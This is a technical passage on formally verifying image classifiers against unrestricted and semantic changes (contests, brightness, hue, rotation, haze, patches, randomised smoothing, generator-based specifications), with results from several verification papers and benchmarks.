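These results show that people notice the changes, which matters if an attacker must stay hidden, but they give little evidence about whether the classifier is at fault. If a dog has an odd colour and everyone still calls it a dog, the classifier must also answer "dog" to satisfy the full property. Testing this property requires asking people which label the image should have, as Song and colleagues did.

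An attacker may not need a generator. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) uses ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs. Its compilers kept a picture only if standard networks misclassified it and gave the correct class less than 15% confidence. People get about 90% of these pictures right, so most of the misclassifications are genuine errors, though some pictures may be unclear to people too.

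### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and other researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a public contest with no limit on distance. People have to judge every submission, they explain, because there is no nearby labelled image to rely on. They also estimate roughly how little norm balls cover. By their formula, balls with a radius of 16 colour steps around each of 40,152 ImageNet test images contain about 1 in $10^{47354}$ of all possible images. (The paper prints $10^{4494}$, apparently a slip.) But nearly all possible images are static, so we can learn little from this figure about the share of recognisable pictures inside the balls.

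The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People find this easy, and networks can get a perfect score on ordinary test images, but nobody can solve it with a few hand-written rules. A defender would submit a network that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive its code and weights and could submit any image.

At least three people would judge each submission. All of them had to say that it definitely contained one of the two objects and definitely not the other, and that they were confident no other judge would disagree. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the image. A photorealistic rendering was allowed, but a toy bird was not. A single image was enough to break a defence, for example one that the judges unanimously called a bicycle and the network classified as a bird, as Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted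 Adversarial Examples Challenge* also explains.

The rules did not penalize a network for abstaining on an attacker's image. To stop it from abstaining on everything, they required it to answer correctly on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. These rules combine the relaxed requirement described earlier, $f(x) \in \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}$, with a minimum share of correct answers. A network could therefore win by abstaining on every tilted or foggy photograph, which would be safe but not very useful.

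The organisers would give half the prize pool to the first defence to survive 90 days after they had accepted it for the prize, and the other half to attackers. They had not yet fixed the size of the pool. They would publish the attacks every week, and a new defence had to withstand all earlier attacks to enter.

### The warm-up and what became of the prize

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted networks to defeat a fixed set of attacks: 1,000 images from an L-infinity ball, 1,000 rotated and shifted images, and 100 images from an L2 attack. Brown and colleagues expected some defences to pass without being robust, and built one. It added random noise to the input and rounded the network's confidence to 0 or 1. The defence stopped both norm-ball attacks because one relied on a steady decision boundary and the other on small changes in confidence.

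The scoreboard on the *unrestricted adversarial examples* page on GitHub allows each network to abstain on a fifth of the images. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% on the rotated and shifted images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two norm-ball attacks. In January 2019 a defended network scored 99.5%, 100% and 95.0% on the same three tests. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100% on every test.

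The organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that notice to April 2020. At some point the project moved from Google's account to that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its code last changed in September 2020, according to a December 2025 listing of *unrestricted adversarial examples*. There is no sign that the full contest ever opened or that anyone won the prize, so the main idea remains untested. A perfect score on 2,100 fixed images is not evidence of how a model would perform against attackers who may submit anything.

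### A definition by vote

Under the contest rules, the judges' vote settles whether a given image refutes a given network's robustness. Nobody has to define "bird" or choose an epsilon, and the attacker can use rotation, an image generator or a camera.

Requiring three judges to agree can still let through images that many people would reject. If 70% of people would call an image a definite bicycle, three judges would all do so about 34% of the time. The rules suggest that an attacker whose image is rejected can upload a similar one. With ten such attempts, each seen by new judges, at least one would pass 98% of the time. A defender could then appeal to a review board, which might ask more people or decide for itself, so in disputed cases the definition depends partly on the board.

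Surviving for 90 days would not prove that a model is robust. If 50 teams each used their full allowance of ten images a day, they would submit 45,000 images. Finding no errors among them would be impressive if the attackers were skilled and the prize large, but it would be weak evidence if few people had tried.

A verifier can't use the vote, because it needs a description of all valid images in a form it can compute with, and the contest provides only a procedure for asking people about one image at a time. The vote has settled labels only for images that people have already judged, and we can check a network on those by running it on each one.

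## Proofs for changes that can be written as formulas

Some of the changes that norm balls leave out follow a formula. For example, brightening a photograph adds the same amount to every pixel, and uniform haze mixes every pixel with the colour of the fog. If a verifier works with the formula directly, its proof covers every picture the formula can produce within a chosen range, such as a range of brightening or haze levels.

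### Two unknowns in place of 3,072

Changing the contrast and brightness of a picture turns each pixel value $x$ into

$$x' = c\,x + b$$

where $c$ sets the contrast and $b$ the brightness, and both are the same for every pixel. For a given photograph the values of $x$ are fixed, so $c$ and $b$ are the only unknowns. A norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

A norm ball can also cover these changes, but it has to be very large. If $b$ can be as much as 0.2, each colour value can change by 51 out of 255, so the L-infinity radius must be at least 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. That ball also contains pictures that most people would mislabel, since Sharif and colleagues made such pictures at half that radius.

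Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, avoid the ball by treating the formula as extra layers in front of the network. Their method is called Semantify-NN. Let $g_x(p)$ be the picture that the formula makes from photograph $x$ with parameters $p$, here $p = (c, b)$. The classifier $f$ and the formula together form a new network whose input is $p$, and the property to prove is

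$$\text{for every } p \text{ in the range}: \quad f(g_x(p)) = f(x)$$

This is local robustness again, except that the box now has two dimensions. Two ReLUs keep pixel values between 0 and 1, as they must be, because $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z-1)$ equals $z$ in that range, 0 below it and 1 above it. The original network doesn't change, and existing verifiers can process the combined network.

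The extra layer helps only if the verifier keeps track of how the pixels move together. Take a picture with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a network that answers A when the first is brighter, so that its margin is $m = x_1' - x_2'$. Let $c$ range from 0.9 to 1.1 and $b$ from −0.2 to 0.2. Interval bound propagation finds that the first pixel lies in [0.34, 0.86] and the second in [0.16, 0.64]. It then subtracts the intervals as if they were unrelated and gets a margin in [−0.30, 0.70], which proves nothing. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN instead bound each number in the network by linear functions of the inputs. With those, $b$ cancels:

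$$m = (0.6c + b) - (0.4c + b) = 0.2c$$

The margin lies in [0.18, 0.22], and the proof succeeds. (Interval bounds would also succeed after cutting the range of $b$ into small enough pieces.)

### Hue, saturation and lightness

Colour changes are less simple than brightness, but many of them consist of straight pieces. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel. As the hue goes once round the wheel, the red component of a pure colour stays at its maximum, falls to zero, stays there and rises again. If $h$ measures the position in sixths of a turn, Mohapatra and colleagues can write this exactly with ReLUs:

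$$\text{red}(h) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(h-1) + \text{ReLU}(h-2) + \text{ReLU}(h-4) - \text{ReLU}(h-5)$$

At $h = 1.5$, a yellowish green, the formula gives 0.5. Similar formulas cover green, blue, saturation (how vivid the colours are) and lightness.

The experiments tested small networks on 200 test images to find the largest change at which the label could still be proved to stay the same. The baseline converts the colour change into an L-infinity ball in pixel space. The table gives averages for one CIFAR-10 network and one trained on German traffic signs, with hue converted to degrees. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found an error, so the true limit can't be higher.

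| Change | Network | Pixel ball | Formula as layers | Layers, range split | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10 | 0.2° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| Hue | traffic signs | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation | traffic signs | 0.010 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10 | 0.0004 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | traffic signs | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

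In five of these six rows, the proof covers at least 90% of the distance to a known error, so better verification could extend it only slightly. A lightness change of 0.244 is about a quarter of the way from black to white.

Across all the networks Mohapatra and colleagues tested, the layers alone increased the provable range by a factor of 40 to 110, somewhat less than the two to three orders of magnitude they claim without splitting the range. Splitting raised the factor to between 46 and 567. These gains are relative to the pixel ball, a weak baseline because it uses one radius for all pixels. Compared with a box that has a separate limit for each pixel, the layers alone increased the range by a factor of 8 to 47.

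They also randomly chose which wrong label to rule out for each image. A proof that rules out every wrong label might cover a smaller range.

### Why rotation is harder

After a rotation, the pixels of the new picture fall between those of the old one, so a program has to interpolate by averaging nearby values. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by one degree moves a corner by about 0.4 pixels, so near the corners, a given old pixel affects a given new pixel only over a range of a few degrees. Plotted against the angle, this effect is a bump, which a straight line approximates poorly, and each new pixel has its own set of bumps.

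Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds covers a set of pictures in one pass, it also covers every weighted average of them. The average of a vertical bar and the same bar turned by 90 degrees is a faint cross, so the verifier can prove the whole quarter turn at once only if the network classifies the cross as a bar too. A network that classifies pictures as people do might not, and the proof would then fail even though the network classifies every rotated bar correctly. Apart from clipping, brightness, contrast and haze don't have this problem, because averaging two hazy versions of a photograph gives a version with an intermediate amount of haze.

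The remedy is to split the range of angles into small intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues found that this could require about 40,000 intervals, so they reduced the computation needed for most of them. They prove robustness for half a degree at a time, dividing each half degree into 100 intervals. They compute the range of each neuron for every interval, merge those ranges, and derive a single set of linear bounds that all 100 intervals share.

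On handwritten digits, this method proved robustness to rotations of up to 43 to 46 degrees on average, while the grid search found errors at 46 to 51 degrees. For traffic signs, the figures were 32 and 33 degrees. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where one network had proofs up to 15 degrees and errors at 38, and another had proofs up to 11 degrees and errors at 31. Whether the networks make errors at the angles in between is unknown. Without splitting the rotations into half-degree intervals, the CIFAR-10 proofs had covered less than a twentieth of a degree. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered images correctly.

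DeepG, a method published by Balunovic and colleagues in 2019, looks for better lines. For each pixel it seeks one linear function of the angle that always lies below the pixel's value and another that always lies above it. It finds candidates by sampling angles and solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Samples alone don't prove that a candidate holds at the angles between them. Suppose a pixel's value is $\theta^2$ as the angle $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1 degree. Samples at the two ends suggest the line $\theta$ as a lower limit, but at half a degree the line is at 0.5 and the pixel's value is only 0.25. DeepG therefore bounds the largest possible error between samples and moves the line down by that much. Here the limits become $\theta - 0.25$ and $\theta$, which are 0.25 apart, whereas a plain interval for the pixel would have width 1.

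Mohapatra and colleagues describe their method as more general and efficient than DeepG, but in their experiments they compare it only with the two pixel-based baselines.

### Haze on speed-limit signs

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, start from conditions that a camera on a road would meet. With haze of density $\varepsilon$ and colour $C$, a pixel becomes

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

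At $\varepsilon = 0$ the picture is unaltered and at $\varepsilon = 1$ only the fog is visible. They also model blur, as a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, and a contrast change that makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker:

$$x' = \frac{x - 0.5\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

Their formal proofs cover haze. The contrast formula divides by $1-\varepsilon$, but setting $c = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$ turns it into $x' = 0.5 + c\,(x - 0.5)$, which is linear in $c$. The layers for brightness and contrast can therefore represent it exactly.

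The proofs cover 30 images of the 70 km/h sign and two small networks that read speed limits, with 81.6% and 84.7% accuracy on unaltered signs. For each image, a complete verifier called Marabou helped find the smallest change that makes each network wrong, measured both as haze and as L-infinity distance. The two measures can rank the networks differently. On one image, network 1B was more robust by L-infinity distance, failing at 0.006 while network 1A failed at 0.002, but 1A was more robust to haze, withstanding a density of up to 0.623 compared with 0.525 for 1B. On another image, both networks failed at a distance of 0.002, but 1A withstood twice as much haze (0.451 against 0.225).

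A distance of 0.002 is half a colour step out of 255, while white haze of density 0.623 moves a black pixel by 159 steps. The networks that failed after an invisible change to each pixel still classified the sign correctly through thick haze. At least for these two networks, the norm radius is therefore a poor guide to robustness to weather.

For all 30 images, testing different haze densities gave the same limit as the proof. A network could fail at a low density and recover at a higher one, and only a proof can rule this out, but it didn't happen here. When a change has a single parameter and the network is small, testing alone may give a limit close to the true one.

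In tests on larger networks, two seemed almost immune to haze on the 50 km/h sign, even at density 1, where the sign is invisible. This is because they label a picture of pure fog as 50 km/h. If an engineer chose the range of haze densities from 0 to 1, a verifier could certify these networks on some images for which the labelling oracle gives no label.

### Stickers and other patches

A patch of tape on a sign is easy for an attacker to apply. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, write a rectangular patch as four extra layers. The first two work out which rows and which columns the patch covers. The third combines the answers for each pixel as

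$$s = \text{ReLU}(\text{row} + \text{column} - 1)$$

which is 1 if the patch covers both the pixel's row and its column, and 0 if it misses either. The last layer replaces $x$ with $x - s\,(x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the patch's colour.

For example, suppose a four-pixel picture has the values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel patch in the top right corner turns 0.6 into 0. If the patch slides down half a pixel, $s$ is 0.5 for both pixels on the right, and they become 0.3 and 0.36. The proof covers such in-between positions, which matters because real tape doesn't line up with a camera's pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues allow only whole-pixel positions for patches and shifts, so they can try every position and don't need a verifier. This takes about a second for a CIFAR-10 image.

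Guo and colleagues prove that deciding robustness to patches is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. Their experiments use networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs. The table gives results for two medium-sized networks, using a patch in which each pixel can change independently up to a limit. Such a patch is like a small norm ball that can be anywhere in the picture.

| Patch | Largest change per pixel | Digits proved robust (of 30) | Traffic signs proved robust (of 21) |
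|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 28 | 13 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.40 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 25 | 12 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.20 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.40 | 8 | 2 |

(The paper reports using 30 images from each dataset, but the traffic-sign counts add up to 21.) Each robust case took two to six minutes.

Guo and colleagues regard their patches as too small to change what a picture shows, but this needs checking for digits. A 5 by 5 patch covers 25 pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to about half their digits by altering about 26 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues could choose pixels anywhere and change them completely, so the comparison exaggerates the danger, but a grey patch in the right place might still close the loop of a digit.

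### Camera movement in 2026

MetaRoom, the camera-motion benchmark in the 2026 competition, tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves or turns slightly. Ladner and colleagues report that the three best tools each proved 93 of the 100 properties, found counterexamples to six and left one unresolved. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, many more than the networks in the haze and patch experiments.

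However, the movements are extremely small, with typical limits of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. If the picture's 56 columns span a 60-degree view, that rotation moves the image by about one four-thousandth of a pixel. People wouldn't notice the difference, and a camera on a moving robot would exceed these limits almost at once.

The benchmark also loses the main advantage of a formula, because the verifier receives a box of limits for 5,376 pixel values instead of the movement's single parameter. The same conversion performed badly in the experiments on colour. A proof for the box is still valid for the camera movement if the limits are correct. But a counterexample may be a picture that no camera position could produce, so the six failures don't prove that the networks would fail in the room.

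Current verifiers could probably handle more of the geometry. α,β-CROWN accepts networks that contain sines and cosines, and it settled 68 of the 69 properties in the power-grid benchmark, which uses such networks. Those networks have at most 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, but the result suggests that rotation formulas no longer need special tools.

### Proofs by random sampling

All the methods so far calculate bounds through the network, so they slow down as it grows. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's answers. The operator makes many randomly changed copies of the picture, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this averaged classifier.

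For brightness, the random change adds an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the whole picture. Suppose the network answers A with probability $p > 0.5$. If an attacker brightens the picture by $b$, the bell curve moves by $b$ and keeps its shape. In the worst case, all the amounts for which the network answers A lie on one side, and the attacker moves the curve away from them. Even then A keeps a majority as long as

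$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, the certificate covers every shift of less than 0.256.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. If the network answers A in all of 1,000 random trials, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.49. More trials would allow a larger radius, but each one requires running the network, and the operator has to repeat them for each new picture.

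The argument requires two changes of the same kind to combine exactly into a single change of that kind. Brightness shifts do this unless pixel values are clipped, but rotations don't. Turning a digital picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 interpolates the pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30 degrees. TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) extends the method to such changes. It samples a grid of angles, bounds how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles, and adds ordinary pixel noise to cover the difference. The researchers who proposed the camera-motion benchmark have also published smoothing methods for camera movement.

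### Forbidding only some mistakes

Formulas can also make the output condition more realistic. Local robustness treats every change of label as equally bad, but mistaking a cat for a dog is usually less serious than mistaking it for a lorry. Qin and colleagues (2019) proposed properties in which the meaning of the labels determines which mistakes matter.

In the simplest version, someone lists a group $G$ of acceptable labels for a picture. Writing $F_j$ for the network's score for label $j$, the condition is that the best score in the group beats every score outside it:

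$$\max_{j \in G} F_j(x') > F_k(x') \quad \text{for every } k \notin G$$

Requiring "cat" to score higher than every forbidden label is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If the scores are 2 for cat, 5 for dog and 3 for lorry, the network outputs "dog", which is acceptable, even though cat scores lower than lorry. The competition's specification format can express the exact condition, because a counterexample is a picture on which some forbidden label scores at least as high as every acceptable one.

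A more flexible version gives each mistake a cost $d_j$ and limits the average cost under the probabilities $p_j$ that the network assigns to the labels:

$$\sum_j d_j\, p_j(x') \le L$$

Suppose there are ten labels, and the penalty is 1 for "dog" and 10 for "lorry". The network's top label always has a probability of at least 1/10, so if that label is "lorry", the average penalty is at least 1. Any limit below 1 on the average penalty therefore rules out that answer. Networks usually compute these probabilities with exponentials, which makes the limit harder to verify than a comparison of scores.

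The competition has a related example for object detection, where a network marks objects in a picture with boxes. The property requires at least one box to identify the right object with enough confidence. Errors in the other boxes do not violate it. α,β-CROWN proved that the property held in 66 of 72 instances.

These conditions are easier to satisfy than the full property, but someone has to decide which mistakes are harmless, and that depends on the use. Reading a 70 km/h sign as 30 avoids speeding but could make a car brake hard on a fast road. A tolerant output condition also doesn't fix a bad input set. If an allowed change really turns the cat into a lorry, the property still forbids the right answer, "lorry".

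### The range, combined changes and what the list leaves out

A proof about a formula applies only to the changes that formula describes. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs more complex models than theirs. Their model obscures everything equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The proof doesn't cover pictures of real fog that no value of $\varepsilon$ reproduces.

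A person also has to choose the range, as with epsilon. The results for hue show where a network changes its answer, not where people do. Rotating a "turn left" sign by 90 degrees can make its arrow point straight ahead, so a certificate for that much rotation would prove that the network gets the rotated sign wrong. Researchers can measure how much haze or rotation people tolerate, which would be a better basis for the range than the engineer's impression.

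Still, a range of this kind is easier to judge than an epsilon. An engineer can get a fair idea of everything in the set by looking at a photograph at a haze density of 0.5 and at several lower densities. A few samples from a norm ball don't give the same assurance, as Gaziv and colleagues' results show.

Combining changes takes a lot of computation when the proof depends on splitting ranges into intervals. With 30 intervals each, rotation, brightness and contrast produce 27,000 combinations, and five such changes produce 24.3 million. At a tenth of a second per combination, checking all five changes takes 28 days for one picture. Linear bounds can reduce the number of intervals, especially for brightness and contrast, but each extra parameter still adds work. The order of the changes can also matter. Tape on a sign turns with the sign, while dirt on the lens stays where it is, so a specification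 that allows both needs a separate layer for each.

Protection against one listed change doesn't imply protection against another. In Paterson and colleagues' tests, a network that was relatively robust to haze did poorly when the contrast changed. An attacker can also look for a change that nobody listed, such as a reflection or a view from an unusual angle. Someone could write a formula for such a change, but they would have to think of it before the attacker did. Other variation, such as the many ways people write a 3, has no known formula, though a generator can learn to imitate it from examples.

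## Proofs over images produced by a generative model

If we connect the output of a generator $G$ to the input of a classifier $f$, the two become a single network that takes a latent code $z$ (a short list of numbers) and returns a label. The property to prove is

$$\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z: \quad f(G(z)) \text{ is correct}$$

where $Z$ is a set of codes, usually a box. The verifier handles $G$ as it handled the formulas for brightness and haze, as extra layers in front of the network, and again has only a few unknowns. But a haze formula needs a photograph to start from, while a generator can produce a whole scene. The proof can therefore cover images that are not close to any test image.

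### Where the correct answer comes from

A specification has to state the correct output for every code in $Z$. If a generator has learned only from unlabelled pictures, the numbers in its code have no agreed meaning, and someone has to look at each image to find out what it shows. Researchers avoid this by giving the generator two kinds of input: a physical state $s$, such as the distance to a line on the road, and a latent code $z$ for everything else, such as wear on the paint. They train it on images recorded together with their states, often in a simulator, which always has the exact position of the camera. After training, the generator produces a view from state $s$, so $s$ is also the answer that a perception network should give:

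$$\text{for every } s \text{ in } S \text{ and } z \text{ in } Z: \quad |f(G(s,z)) - s| \le e$$

where $e$ is the largest acceptable error. Unlike local robustness, this property can cover every distance from 1 to 2 metres and require a different answer at each.

This works only if the generator places things accurately. Suppose $e$ is 0.25 metres and the generator, given a distance of 2.0 metres, draws the line 2.1 metres away. A network that passes the check may answer 1.75 metres, which is 0.35 metres from the distance shown in the picture. Placement errors of up to 0.1 metres therefore weaken the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.35 metres. If they exceed 0.25 metres, even a network that reads every picture perfectly will fail the check.

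### Distance to a lane marking

*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) is an early example. Its perception network estimates how far a vehicle is from a lane marking.

They recorded 10,000 images in a driving simulator and reduced each to a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The generator takes the vehicle's distance and angle to the line as input. Judging from its description, it has only about 4,400 parameters. The region they checked runs from 0.37 to 3 metres left of the line and covers about 11 degrees of angle. They divided it into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by half a degree, and used a solver called dReal to try to prove for each cell that the error stays below 0.25 metres.

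In 208 hours, the solver proved 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The failures occurred close to the line at negative angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones, so an engineer would know where to collect more training data. If a vehicle's distances and angles were spread evenly over the region, the proofs would guarantee an error below 0.25 metres on at least 54.5% of the generated views.

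In a second experiment, some of the lines had a gap of varying width. Distance and angle don't describe the gap, so the generator learned to represent it with one latent number. The perception network also had to change, and the permitted error rose to 0.5 metres. Of 242 cells, the solver proved that the error stays within this limit for 89, refuted it for 88 and left 65 undecided. These cells cover only latent values between −0.1 and 0.1. If the values follow a standard normal distribution, as is usual for this type of generator, this range contains about 8% of them.

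The simulator had recorded views only at fixed steps of camera rotation, and the generator filled in the angles between them. Serrano and colleagues report that it does so correctly. But the only figure they give for image quality, an average structural similarity of 0.823 out of 1, compares generated images with recorded ones, so it doesn't measure how accurate the intermediate views are.

### Steering an aircraft along a runway

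Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the same construction to a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. A camera on the right wing of a small Cessna films the runway. From each image the network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$, and a simple rule sets the steering angle:

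$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre.

The training data consisted of 10,000 simulated images taken along one 200-metre stretch of one runway, at positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. The generator was a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network). In a GAN, the generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A conditional GAN's generator also receives the state, here $p$ and $\theta$. Two latent numbers were meant to capture other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

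Most verifiers of the time could not process the first generator's design, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it. They joined this network to the controller, and the combined network had four inputs instead of the 128 pixel values of an 8 by 16 image. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists replacing the generator among several simplifications that made the proof feasible. Another was shrinking the images, which started as colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers.

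Each steering command changes the position from which the camera takes the next image, so a proof about a single image isn't enough. Katz and colleagues divided the states into cells. For each cell, the verifier found the lowest and highest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They then used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach at the next step. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it lies off the runway or if the aircraft could get from it to another possibly unsafe cell. All remaining cells are safe. Each step overestimates what can happen, so a possibly unsafe cell may in fact be safe.

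They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it near the centre within a few seconds, for all images the generator can produce. The method lets the latent numbers change freely from one step to the next, so the result holds for the worst possible sequence of generated images.

The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark uses this joined network, which has about 203,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and refuting one. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours, so the time limit averaged at most six minutes per property. This is a large improvement on the 208 hours of 2020, although the tasks differ.

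Each of the 59 proofs shows that the network's output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula over part of the state space. The proofs don't establish that the aircraft is safe, but an engineer can use the formula and its margin to analyse the aircraft's motion. The benchmark restricts both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, whereas Katz and colleagues drew them from −1 to 1, so it leaves out 36% of the latent codes.

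### Learned changes to a given picture

For a task such as reading digits, no physical state determines the answer, but a generator can still help if it learns how a given picture may change. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) start from pairs of a picture $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$, such as the same scene in different light. They train a generator $g(x,z)$ to produce $\tilde{x}$ from $x$ and a latent code $z$. The set to protect against contains the pictures $g(x,z)$ for all codes $z$ up to a certain norm, and the correct label for each is that of $x$.

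They set two conditions for a good set. The first is that it should contain a close match for each real alteration:

$$\text{for each pair } (x,\tilde{x}) \text{ there is a code } z \text{ with } \|z\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \|g(x,z)-\tilde{x}\| \le \delta$$

A set could meet the first condition by containing almost every picture, so the second requires real alterations to be likely when codes are drawn at random from the set. Neither condition involves asking people whether the generated pictures keep their label. The second condition also concerns typical codes, while a verifier has to consider every code, including rare ones that produce odd pictures.

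The dist-shift benchmark in the 2026 competition is a current example of a learned set. Its generator takes a handwritten digit and a code for how far to slant it, and a classifier labels the resulting image. The joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. Of their 792 inputs, 784 are the fixed pixels of the original digit, so the verifier has eight unknowns. Six tools settled all 72 properties, proving 64 and refuting eight, within time limits that averaged at most five minutes.

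Slanting has a simple formula, so this benchmark is mainly useful as a test of the method. Changes without a formula need larger generators, and a verifier has to compute bounds through the generator as well as the classifier. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) reduces this computation by adding an invertible encoding layer to the network under test, so the verifier can work with sets of latent codes without passing them through a large image generator.

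### Recent work on driving and on diffusion models

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, take the correct answer from recorded driving. They train a variational autoencoder on images from a driving simulator. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. They label each code with the control action recorded for its image and enclose the codes for each type of action in a region with flat sides. Then they connect the decoder to the controller and use α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that every code in the "left turn" region makes the controller steer left. They also train the autoencoder on altered images to cover changes in brightness, position and blur.

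This removes the need to describe the scene by a few physical quantities, but the correct answers are less certain. Each region also includes codes between those of recorded images, for which nobody has recorded a correct action. The controller was trained on the same images, so if the recorded driving contains a bad habit, the specification may require it. Parameshwaran and Wang present a theorem that verifying the joined network is equivalent to verifying the controller. This equivalence can hold only for images that the decoder can reproduce.

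The cGAN benchmark in the competition has a similar weakness. Its generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent numbers, and produces camera images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The generator's own discriminator estimates the distance from the image, and each property requires that estimate to stay close to the distance the generator was given. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unresolved. Since the two networks were trained together, a proof shows only that they are consistent with each other. If both had learned to treat a vehicle at 12 metres as one at 10, the property could still hold. A refuted property doesn't show which network is wrong. This isn't a flaw in the benchmark's design, since its stated purpose is to test generators, but its results shouldn't be taken as proofs about a separate perception system.

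The results of these checks are as follows:

| Task | State inputs | Latent inputs | Image size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to lane marking | 2 | 0 | 16 × 16 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| The same, with gaps in the line | 2 | 1 | 16 × 16 | 89 | 88 | 65 |
| Aircraft steering (LinearizeNN) | 2 | 2 | 8 × 16 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to vehicle (cGAN) | 1 | 4 | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
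| Slanted digits (dist-shift) | none | 8 | 28 × 28 | 64 | 8 | 0 |

These images are all far smaller than an ordinary photograph. Generating larger, more realistic ones would probably require diffusion models, which are harder to verify because they run a network many times to produce one image. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels also starts from noise the same size as the image, so the verifier has as many unknowns as it would for a norm ball.

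Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) show in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* that verifiers can handle some diffusion models, though the models they used generate planned movements rather than pictures. They search the latent space for boxes in which every code produces a plan that meets a given requirement, then restrict the model to codes from those boxes. They tested this on four planning tasks.

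One could use the same idea to remove codes that produce bad images, but no formula exists for "a picture that people would recognise as a 3", whereas Giacomarra and colleagues can write their requirements as formulas about positions and times.

### Missing images and wrong images

A generator may be unable to produce some of the images that matter to people, and the proof then doesn't cover them. For example, the taxiing generator was trained on one short stretch of a simulated runway, so nobody should expect the proof to apply to a runway with snow on the centreline.

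Proofs get easier as the generator's coverage shrinks, because the verifier has fewer different images to account for. One of the two ways Katz and colleagues trained their simplified generator led to signs of mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces nearly the same image whatever the latent numbers are. If the taxiing generator ignored its latent numbers completely, the controller would have to handle only one image for each state. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence about a real system only if someone has also measured how much variety the generator captures.

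Some details that a generator can't produce don't matter. The generator in Serrano and colleagues' first experiment builds its pictures from 64 blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, each determined by a single number, so it can't produce arbitrary patterns within a block. But the perception network begins by averaging each block, which would remove most of that detail anyway.

A generator can also produce images that people would reject or label differently. For example, people gave the intended label to only 84% to 91% of Song and colleagues' generated images. The property still requires the network to give the stated answer for every code in $Z$. If an image shows nothing recognisable, the requirement is pointless, and a good network may fail it. If a code for a 3 produces a clear 8, a network that passes the check will misread that 8.

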